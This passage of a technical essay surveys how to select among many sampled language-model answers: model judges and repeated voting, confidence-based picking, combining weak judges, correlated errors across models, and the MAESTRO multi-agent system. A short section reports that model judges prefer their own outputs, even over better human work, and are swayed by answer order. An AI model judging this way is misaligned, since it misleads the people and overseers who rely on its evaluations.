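The judge first gave each patch five yes-or-no verdicts, and in the best setting the system dropped patches that received no "yes". The judge then compared the remaining patches in pairs. For each pair, it had to output what was probably wrong in the original code, what each patch changed and whether either might break something else. It was given every pair in both orders, and a patch won only if both verdicts favoured it. The system returned the patch with the most wins.

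A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the issues. Coverage with eight attempts was 79.0 per cent, and the patch the judge selected was correct on 76.4 per cent. The judge therefore achieved 9.4 of the 12 percentage points of possible improvement, or 78.3 per cent. However, the single-attempt figure comes from a separate run. The eight patches in the pool had an average accuracy of 68.4 per cent, and measured from that baseline, the judge achieved about 75 per cent of the possible improvement.

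Identification was therefore 0.97. Picking one of the eight patches at random would already give 0.87, because nearly every attempt succeeded on most issues that the model could solve at all.

Of the 118 issues that the system failed to solve, 105 had no correct patch in the pool and only 13 were selection errors, so a better judge could add little. More attempts from the same model would not help much either, since sixteen attempts raised coverage only to 79.2 per cent.

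Judges did worse on patches from other models. The next table gives the results, in percentages, when a judge compared pairs of patches, with three votes per pair and no yes-or-no verdicts.

| Model that wrote the patches | Random pick | Shortest patch | Model judge | Coverage | Recovery by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 69.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 46 |
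| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 29.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 58 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27 |

Returning the shortest of Gemma's patches worked better than using the judge's pick, but the same rule did far worse than picking at random for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An operator would need problems with known answers to find out which rule suits a model.

### What extra samples cannot tell a judge

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that coverage alone cannot guarantee good selection. Suppose a model answers with a number from 1 to 10, choosing each equally often. Nine of the numbers are correct, and the selector doesn't know which one is wrong. Coverage is 90 per cent with one candidate and 99 per cent with two, but the samples look the same whichever number is wrong, so they don't help the selector avoid it.

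Suppose a judge must choose between 3 and 7. A useful judge picks the correct number more than half the time, whichever number that is. But this judge has the same evidence whether 3 or 7 is correct, so it must pick 7 with the same probability in both cases. It therefore can't do better than chance in both, even after a million more samples.

Samples can still help a judge. Majority voting uses only the samples, and it works when the correct answer is the most common one. But the proof shows that frequency and correctness need not be linked. When they aren't, the judge needs other information, such as the result of running a program.

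An experiment on a fixed pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, with coverage of 79.2 per cent, supports this. The experiment varied only what the judge could read. When the judge saw just the issue and the patches, its choices solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks and recovered 24 per cent of the gap. When it could also read the rest of the code, its choices solved 69.6 per cent and recovered 40 per cent, though each judgement took much longer.

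These recovery figures imply a single-attempt accuracy of about 63 per cent. With the 66.4 per cent in the table above as the baseline, recovery would be about 5 and 25 per cent. The improvement of 2.6 points, or thirteen tasks, does not depend on the baseline.

A program that checks answers exactly can replace a model judge. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, the first candidate was right 59.5 per cent of the time. A model judge raised this to 99.0 per cent with five candidates. A simple program that checks plans did equally well while using less than a sixth as many tokens.

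A judge can also select candidates by the wrong criterion. In CommonGen, the task is to write text that uses every word on a list. Pairwise comparison lowered success on this task from 80.5 to 73.0 per cent, perhaps because the judge chose text that read better over text that included all the words.

### Does it help to repeat a comparison?

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that many comparisons can turn a slight preference for correct candidates into reliable selection. Suppose the judge prefers the correct candidate in every correct–wrong pair with probability at least 1/2 + σ, where σ is the judge's edge. If the judge casts r independent votes on each pair, the wrong candidate wins or ties the majority vote with probability at most exp(−2rσ²).

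A pool of n candidates has at most n² such pairs. If it contains a correct candidate, the chance that some wrong candidate holds its own against a correct one is therefore at most

n² × exp(−2rσ²).

Otherwise, every correct candidate beats every wrong one. If there are w wrong candidates, each correct one then has at least w wins and each wrong one has at most w − 1, so the candidate with the most wins is correct. Running yes-or-no checks beforehand can tighten the bound. If each check rejects a wrong candidate with probability at least β and never rejects a correct one, m checks multiply the bound by (1 − β)^m.

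For eight candidates, reducing the bound to 5 per cent takes about 23 votes per pair when σ = 0.4 and about 360 when σ = 0.1. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes may be enough. For sixteen candidates and σ = 0.1, the requirement rises only to about 430 votes per pair, but the number of pairs grows from 28 to 120, so the total number of votes is about five times as large.

The theorem needs the votes to be independent and the edge to be positive on every pair. For a fixed pair, separate calls to a judge can give independent votes, but a positive edge on every pair is much less realistic. If a judge model misinterprets what a program should do, it will pick the same wrong patch nearly every time, and adding votes makes that patch more likely to win.

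Two hypothetical judges are each right in 70 per cent of single comparisons. The first has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each pair, and taking the majority of fifteen votes raises that to 95 per cent. The second is always right on 70 per cent of the pairs and always wrong on the others, so its accuracy stays at 70 per cent however many votes are taken. Both have an average edge of 0.2, and one vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish them.

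The nano judge on SWE-bench behaved more like the second. The table shows its results on the fixed pool of eight patches, with the cost per task in dollars.

| Judging | Cost of judging | Total cost | Tasks solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 68.4% | 0% |
| 1 vote per pair | 0.07 | 0.97 | 75.5% | 67% |
| 3 votes per pair | 0.21 | 1.10 | 76.2% | 73% |
| 5 votes per pair | 0.34 | 1.24 | 76.2% | 74% |
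| 15 votes per pair | 0.96 | 1.85 | 75.9% | 71% |
| 5 verdicts per patch, 3 votes per pair | 0.35 | 1.25 | 76.4% | 75% |

The first vote brought most of the gain, and going from three votes to fifteen brought none. If random noise had caused the remaining errors, fifteen votes should have removed many of them and brought accuracy closer to the coverage of 79.0 per cent. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about scores in *FUSE*. The average of one judge's repeated scores converges to that judge's average opinion of each candidate, which may be wrong.

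For comparison, Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a result of 76.4 per cent at $1.05 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. The conditions differed, so this shows only that the costs are similar. Judging accounted for only 2.8 per cent of all tokens on SWE-bench, because reading and editing a code repository takes far more text than comparing patches. On the mathematics problems, it accounted for 98 per cent.

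### Choosing by stated confidence

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested using a model's stated confidence to choose among its answers to 544 questions that require long web searches. They built the questions from links between obscure Wikipedia pages, so that many candidates satisfy each clue but only one should satisfy them all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question sixteen times and stated its confidence each time.

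DeepSeek-V4-Flash's coverage rose from 9.3 per cent with one attempt to 38.3 per cent with sixteen. Its most confident answer was right 24.6 per cent of the time, more often than the answer chosen by majority voting or by a vote weighted by confidence. Identification was therefore 0.64 (24.6 divided by 38.3), and recovery, the share of the gain in coverage that remained after selection, was 53 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the best single-attempt score of any model, 34.7 per cent, which was below DeepSeek-V4-Flash's coverage with sixteen attempts but above its score after selection.

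This is a good result for a badly calibrated model. Its calibration error, the difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 48 per cent. But selection depends only on which answer has the highest confidence. A model that assigns 95 per cent confidence to correct answers and 85 per cent to wrong ones is far too confident, yet its most confident answer is always correct if the pool contains a correct one.

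The type of question probably also makes the correct answer easier to identify. An agent that has found a page matching every clue has good evidence for its answer, whereas one that ran out of leads has to guess. Voting is less likely to pick a correct answer when only one or two of the sixteen are correct. Confidence is likely to be less useful when a model repeats the same mistake with high confidence.

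### Combining several weak judges

Since repeating one judge helps little, a system can use several different judges. The simplest method averages their scores, but poor judges then count as much as good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open judges and reward models, whose success rates at selecting answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting the scores, with weights learned from a large set of labelled answers, beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When they used labels for only 1 per cent of the problems, accuracy dropped by 20.1 per cent on average.

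Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the judges agree. Suppose three judges vote on whether candidates are correct, half the candidates are correct, and the judges err independently. Judges 1 and 2 agree 66 per cent of the time, judges 1 and 3 agree 58 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 agree 54 per cent. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. If u is twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, independence implies that c for any two judges is the product of their u values. Then

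u₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64,

so u₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third, without a single labelled answer.

The method goes wrong when judges share errors. If judges 2 and 3 share some mistakes and agree 60 per cent of the time instead of 54, the estimates become 75, 82 and 66 per cent, which makes the second judge look better than the first. Shared errors are common in practice. Lee and colleagues found strong correlations between the reward models in Weaver's data, even among candidates that were all correct or all wrong.

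Weaver turns every score into a yes or a no, discards poor judges and uses a few labelled problems to estimate how many candidates are correct. FUSE, the method of Lee and colleagues, needs no labels. It searches for score thresholds that make groups of three judges look as independent as possible, estimates each judge's accuracy from their votes, and uses those estimates to fit a weighting of the original scores. It can do this separately for each problem, so a judge can count for more in chemistry than in algebra. FUSE requires more than half of the judges to be better than chance.

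The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with 100 candidates from two Llama models. Weaver had labels for 5 per cent of the problems in this comparison. Its figures include corrections that Lee and colleagues made after rerunning its code.

| Test and model | One attempt | Majority voting | Plain average of judges | Weaver | FUSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 70B | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
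| MMLU Pro, 70B | 69.9 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 70B | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 28.3 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 42.7 | 95.0 |

For the larger model, the combinations recovered at least about two-thirds of the gap on every test and nearly all of it on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The smaller model had higher coverage on GPQA Diamond, but the combinations recovered only 22 to 27 per cent of its gap. Its success rate of 28 per cent was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so most of its correct candidates were probably guesses.

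Lee and colleagues also tested newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 candidates for each of 649 questions, and seven models, including GPT-5.2, judged them. The team kept only questions Gemini had answered correctly at least once, so coverage was close to 100 per cent.

Picking at random was right 52.1 per cent of the time. A plain average of the judges reached 51.4 per cent, Weaver 51.2, the best single judge 53.5 and FUSE 54.3. FUSE recovered less than 5 per cent of the gap. With 649 questions, differences of a point or two are weak evidence of which method is better, but every method clearly missed most of the available gain. The four stronger judges tended to make the same errors, which limits what any combination can achieve.

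Weak judges can do better when combined if their errors differ. On 123 problems adapted from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of the nine open models used as judges were only slightly better than chance at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but their errors were nearly independent. A plain average of their judgements and FUSE each picked a correct solution 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for a random pick, 57.7 for majority voting and 59.7 for the best single judge.

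### Training a selector

Running dozens of judges on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score from the problem and one candidate. It kept 98.7 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for judging by up to 99.97 per cent. Lee and colleagues point out that a fixed model like this may fail on problems unlike those it was trained on, whereas FUSE computes new weights for each problem.

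The small model learns from other judges' scores, so it picks up the mistakes they share. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues instead trained their scorer on known answers, which avoids this problem but requires questions with reliable labels. MAESTRO also trains its selector, which chooses among candidates from several agents.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues list known biases of model judges, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order of the answers. Epoch AI tested recent models on its own research work and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

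A judge's bias toward its own style matters most when the candidates come from several models. If the judge wrote every candidate, the bias raises all the scores equally and does not change the winner. GPT-5.4 nano recovered about three-quarters of the gap when it judged its own patches. In a mixed pool, the bias can make a judge pick its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Using a judge that wrote none of the candidates avoids this.

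Self-judging has a second weakness, which applies even when all the candidates come from one model. A misunderstanding that led the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer correct.

### Judging research proposals

When no one can check whether a candidate is correct, selection depends on judgement alone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a judge could not favour one because of its author.

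Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time.

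The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged from about 41 per cent upwards. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five points. If all nineteen models had guessed independently, the expected best score would be about 60 per cent. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which is one sign of real ability, although chance could also explain much of that difference. It agreed 58 per cent of the time when it scored proposals one at a time instead of comparing them.

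Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and two other new models scored near chance.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of error. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

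The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong themselves. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time and better tools might help both the researchers and the model, but only carrying out the proposed research could show whose choices were better.

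## How alike are answers from one model and from different models?

For a given problem and prompt, repeated answers from one model are statistically independent, like rolls of a loaded die, but they often match because a few answers are much more likely than the rest. The most likely answers differ between models, but the models' mistakes overlap far more than they would by chance, so a pool of answers from several models also contains less information than you would expect from its size.

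### What "correlated samples" can mean

Researchers often call repeated samples correlated when they mean that the samples share a problem's difficulty. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the problems in a benchmark and 0.1 on the other half. On a problem picked at random, each of two candidates has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the candidates were independent, both would be right 25 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41 per cent. It is higher because a problem is probably easy if the first candidate is right, which makes the second more likely to be right. But someone who already knows the problem's success rate learns nothing about the second candidate from the first.

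Dependence between draws is different because it remains even when the problem is known. It can arise when one candidate's text is included in the prompt for another, as when agents read each other's answers, or when something that varies between sessions affects every candidate in a session. Neither happens in ordinary repeated sampling.

Samples can also look alike because the model concentrates on a few answers. If it gives the answer 12 half the time, two independent draws will both be 12 a quarter of the time. This concentration determines how many different answers a pool contains and which one wins a vote. It is also why the attempts in Bay and Yearick's log repeated each other so often, even though they were independent.

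### The effective number of samples

The usual formula for the effective number of samples comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. Members of one household tend to resemble each other, so a pollster learns less from interviewing five of them than from interviewing five strangers. Bay and Yearick treat each problem as a household and its candidate answers as the members.

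Score each candidate 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the overall success rate is s, each score has variance s(1 − s). If any two scores for the same problem have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρs(1 − s). The variance of the number of correct candidates is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

n × s(1 − s) + n(n − 1) × ρs(1 − s) = n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share that is correct, s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With m independent draws, that variance would be s(1 − s)/m. The two are equal when

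m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number of samples. It equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any positive ρ, it approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten:

| Candidates | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

The tenth candidate adds about a quarter of an independent draw, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one.

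The formula measures how precise an average is and does not determine coverage. When draws are independent given the problem, ρ is the variance of the success rate across problems divided by s(1 − s). In the benchmark above, that is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so 100 candidates have an effective number of 1.6. Suppose that on a second benchmark the model always solves 32 per cent of the problems, never solves another 32 per cent, and solves each of the rest half the time. This benchmark has the same s and ρ, but 100 candidates per problem give a coverage of 0.68, compared with almost 1.00 on the first.

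The formula also does not determine which answer wins a vote. On the hard problems in the first benchmark, the correct answer appears 10 per cent of the time. If every wrong answer is rarer than that, a large vote solves the whole benchmark, but if a single wrong answer makes up the other 90 per cent, the vote solves only half of it. In both cases ρ is 0.64, because it depends only on whether candidates are right or wrong, not on which wrong answers they give.

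### When 10,000 samples are worth two

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from the logs of Brown and colleagues, who drew 10,000 candidates per problem. It was 0.41 and 0.47 for two Llama-3 models on grade-school mathematics, and 0.48 and 0.61 on the harder MATH problems. The limit 1/ρ is therefore between 1.6 and 2.5, which is why they say 10,000 samples of a problem are worth about two.

These values reflect shared difficulty, which is separate from dependence between draws. In Bay and Yearick's log of five sessions with a small Llama model, differences between sessions produced a correlation of only about 0.0007. At that correlation, 256 attempts in one session are equivalent to about 217 independent attempts.

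The "worth two" result applies to estimating a benchmark score. Suppose a researcher uses 128 MATH problems to estimate how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct does on problems of that kind. Its success rate is 0.27, and ρ is 0.48. One attempt per problem gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the standard error is still 2.7 points, because the 128 problems may happen to be easier or harder than usual. One attempt at each of 267 problems would be just as precise.

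If the researcher cares only about those 128 problems, that source of error disappears. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the standard error is then about 0.03 points, and every attempt counts in full. The extra attempts also raise coverage. With these values of s and ρ, two attempts per problem would cover about 37 per cent of the problems, while 10,000 cover more than 95 per cent.

### When the system returns an average

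If a system's answer is an average, the effective number of samples describes how good that answer is. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drink. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and averaged the answers on the same scale.

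They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that differs from answer to answer. Averaging N answers shrinks only the remainder, so the expected squared error is

b² + A + B/N,

where b is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of its average error across questions, and B is the typical variance among answers to the same question. However large N is, b² + A remains.

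Within a question, the remainders of two answers were practically uncorrelated, as independent sampling implies. But A made up 90.6 per cent of the variance for the median model. This share is ρ, so thirty answers are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth for every question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

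Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of A. The models were fairly small and could not reason at length, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

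The largest study of shared mistakes is Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random errors. On the second, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random errors.

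Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. The measure therefore compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

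similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree by chance on a fraction 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.65 of them. If they agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

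Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

Shared mistakes also affect model judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Choosing a judge that wrote none of the candidates therefore reduces self-preference but may not remove it.

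Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) applied Kish's formula to a panel of nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

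The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Some pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" label may be defensible. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

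Other studies from 2026 give correlations for different tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last column of the table gives 1/ρ for different models. However many models are used, their answers are worth at most this many independent answers.

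| Study | Task | ρ, same model | ρ, different models | Limit, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Benchmark questions | 0.80 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Reasoning problems | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Fermi questions | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | – | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | – | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Same-model correlations are high because a question that is hard for a model is hard each time the model answers it. The correlation is lower between different models because the questions that are hard for them differ somewhat. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the correlation between models from the same family was in between, at 0.52.

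The forecasting figure needs more caution. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the average of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research that may not have used comparable questions.

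### What a correlation between pairs leaves out

Pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group of models fails. In an invented example, three models answer yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The three models can still fail together in very different ways:

| Pattern of errors | Coverage | Accuracy of majority vote |
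|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Always none or exactly two wrong | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Always exactly one or all three wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the four possibilities (nobody wrong, or one of the three pairs wrong) are equally likely. At least one model is right every time, but three-quarters of the time the other two are wrong and outvote it. The third row also has four equally likely possibilities, and the vote is right whenever any model is right. The effective number of votes is three in every row.

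Chen measured directly how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2 per cent. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Two estimates based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1 and 2.3 per cent. Estimating from these correlations matched the data for pairs of models but became less accurate as the group grew, which suggests that nearly every model fails on the same small set of problems.

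The question format also mattered. For each of 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, no model correctly answered ten of the questions. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference.

A group of models can have high coverage even when its majority vote is less accurate than its best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a legal benchmark. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

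### Similarity without a correct answer

Models also resemble each other on open-ended requests, where many answers are acceptable. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. It measured how similar the responses were with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. Responses by one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

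These scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. The original study reported 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, which usually answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this baseline.

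Concentration is easier to see in the content of the answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared time to a river, as did 90.2 per cent of responses from 43 of the original study's models. Neither study shows whether models are more repetitive than people, who also often compare time to a river.

### Ways to spread the answers, and what they cost

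Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied candidates, but they often still centre on the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of the estimates more than quadrupled, while the error of a ten-answer average changed by at most about 1 per cent. Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.2 votes at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.5. Very high temperatures can also make text incoherent. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0 with a sampling rule that drops tokens much less likely than the top one, and 61 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

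Varying the prompt changes the policy more directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured variety of the text. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The share of responses with no clear idea roughly doubled. The study did not measure quality.

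A new prompt can make answers both more varied and worse. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the models listed the factors in an estimate and a program multiplied them. The answers became much more spread out, and the share that were wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. Giving each agent a different template for breaking down the question seemed to reduce the error by 4.6 per cent, but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so the panel was worth only 1.9 votes, down from 2.2.

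A third approach is to ask for several different answers in a single response. This makes the candidates dependent, because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. Suppose a model answers 12 half the time and 15, the correct answer, a third of the time. Two independent draws include 15 with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56, whereas a list of the model's two most likely answers always includes it.

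In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a task where the most plausible answer is often wrong. A model reads a person's past comments on the forum Hacker News and predicts which of several listed positions they will take in a new discussion. With Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several answers and gives a probability for each. The table compares this with Universal Self-Consistency, which selects among separate answers by agreement. The results are for Gemini 3.7 Flash with four candidates, and accuracy is calculated as the product of the other two columns.

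| Method | Coverage | Identification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Self-Consistency | 33.8% | 81% | 27% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25% |

Verbalized Sampling more than doubled coverage, but none of that gain remained after selection. With all three models tested, it was less accurate than asking for one answer directly.

Neither high figure shows much skill. Discussions had about six possible positions on average, so four different positions chosen at random would include the right one about two-thirds of the time. The 73.2 per cent coverage is only slightly better than that, and the 34.8 per cent identification is not far above the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four at random. The consensus method's identification was high because it produced only about 1.3 different positions per pool, so when the right position was present, it was often the only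 one.

Zhao and colleagues did better by scoring every listed position directly and adding a separate score for how well the person's past comments supported it. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this raised an evaluation score that weights rare and common positions equally from 19.3 to 21.8 out of 100. Because the method considers every position, its coverage is complete and all its remaining errors are in selection.

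## Is it better to add agents or samples per agent?

Adding agents helps if they make different mistakes and are about as accurate as the best agent available. If every agent uses the same model and nearly the same prompt, three agents with four samples each perform about the same as one agent with twelve. A less accurate agent can make the pool worse, even if its mistakes are different.

### How MAESTRO works

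Yang and colleagues studied this choice with MAESTRO, the system for which they defined coverage and identification probability. In each round, each of M agents generates K candidate answers. A central agent reads all M × K candidates, writes a short justification and picks one. It sends its choice and justification to the other agents, which answer the question again and can also see their own earlier solutions. About a tenth of the new candidates come from the original prompt without this message, so that the agents don't all follow the central agent. MAESTRO normally uses three agents and three rounds.

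The paper proves a bound on how often the central agent succeeds. Suppose that in every round, whatever happened earlier, coverage is at least p and identification is at least q. Each round then succeeds with probability at least pq, so R rounds all fail with probability at most (1 − pq)^R, and

P(at least one round succeeds) ≥ 1 − (1 − pq)^R.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, three rounds give a probability of at least 0.91. But the central agent may pick a correct candidate in one round and a wrong one in the next, and the system returns only the agent's last choice. The condition on p and q is also hard to meet, because some problems have coverage close to zero and a wrong message in one round can mislead the agents in the next.

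On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, MAESTRO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a coverage of 0.976 and an identification of 0.892. Putting these averages into the formula for the bound with three rounds gives 0.998, but actual accuracy was 0.870, the product of coverage and identification. Further rounds therefore don't act like independent retries.

Since coverage was already high, the team tried to improve identification by training the central agent with reinforcement learning. The training rewards the agent for picking a correct candidate and teaches it to rank justifications for correct candidates above those for wrong ones. Identification rose to 0.914 and accuracy to 0.893, while coverage barely changed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised identification from 0.952 to 0.961 and accuracy from 0.941 to 0.951.

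AMC, a set of harder competition problems, left more room for improvement in both coverage and identification. Before training, the Llama version had an identification of 0.455 and an accuracy of 0.237, which implies a coverage of about 0.52. The central agent did worse when it saw the candidates' final answers without their reasoning. It also did worse when it had to write its own solution instead of picking one. Coverage was similar in that case, so the drop came from lower identification.

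### MAESTRO with more agents or more samples

The team separately varied the number of agents and the number of samples per agent, using the trained central agent. The table is based on the assumption that the tests with two and four agents used three samples per agent, which appears to be the usual setting.

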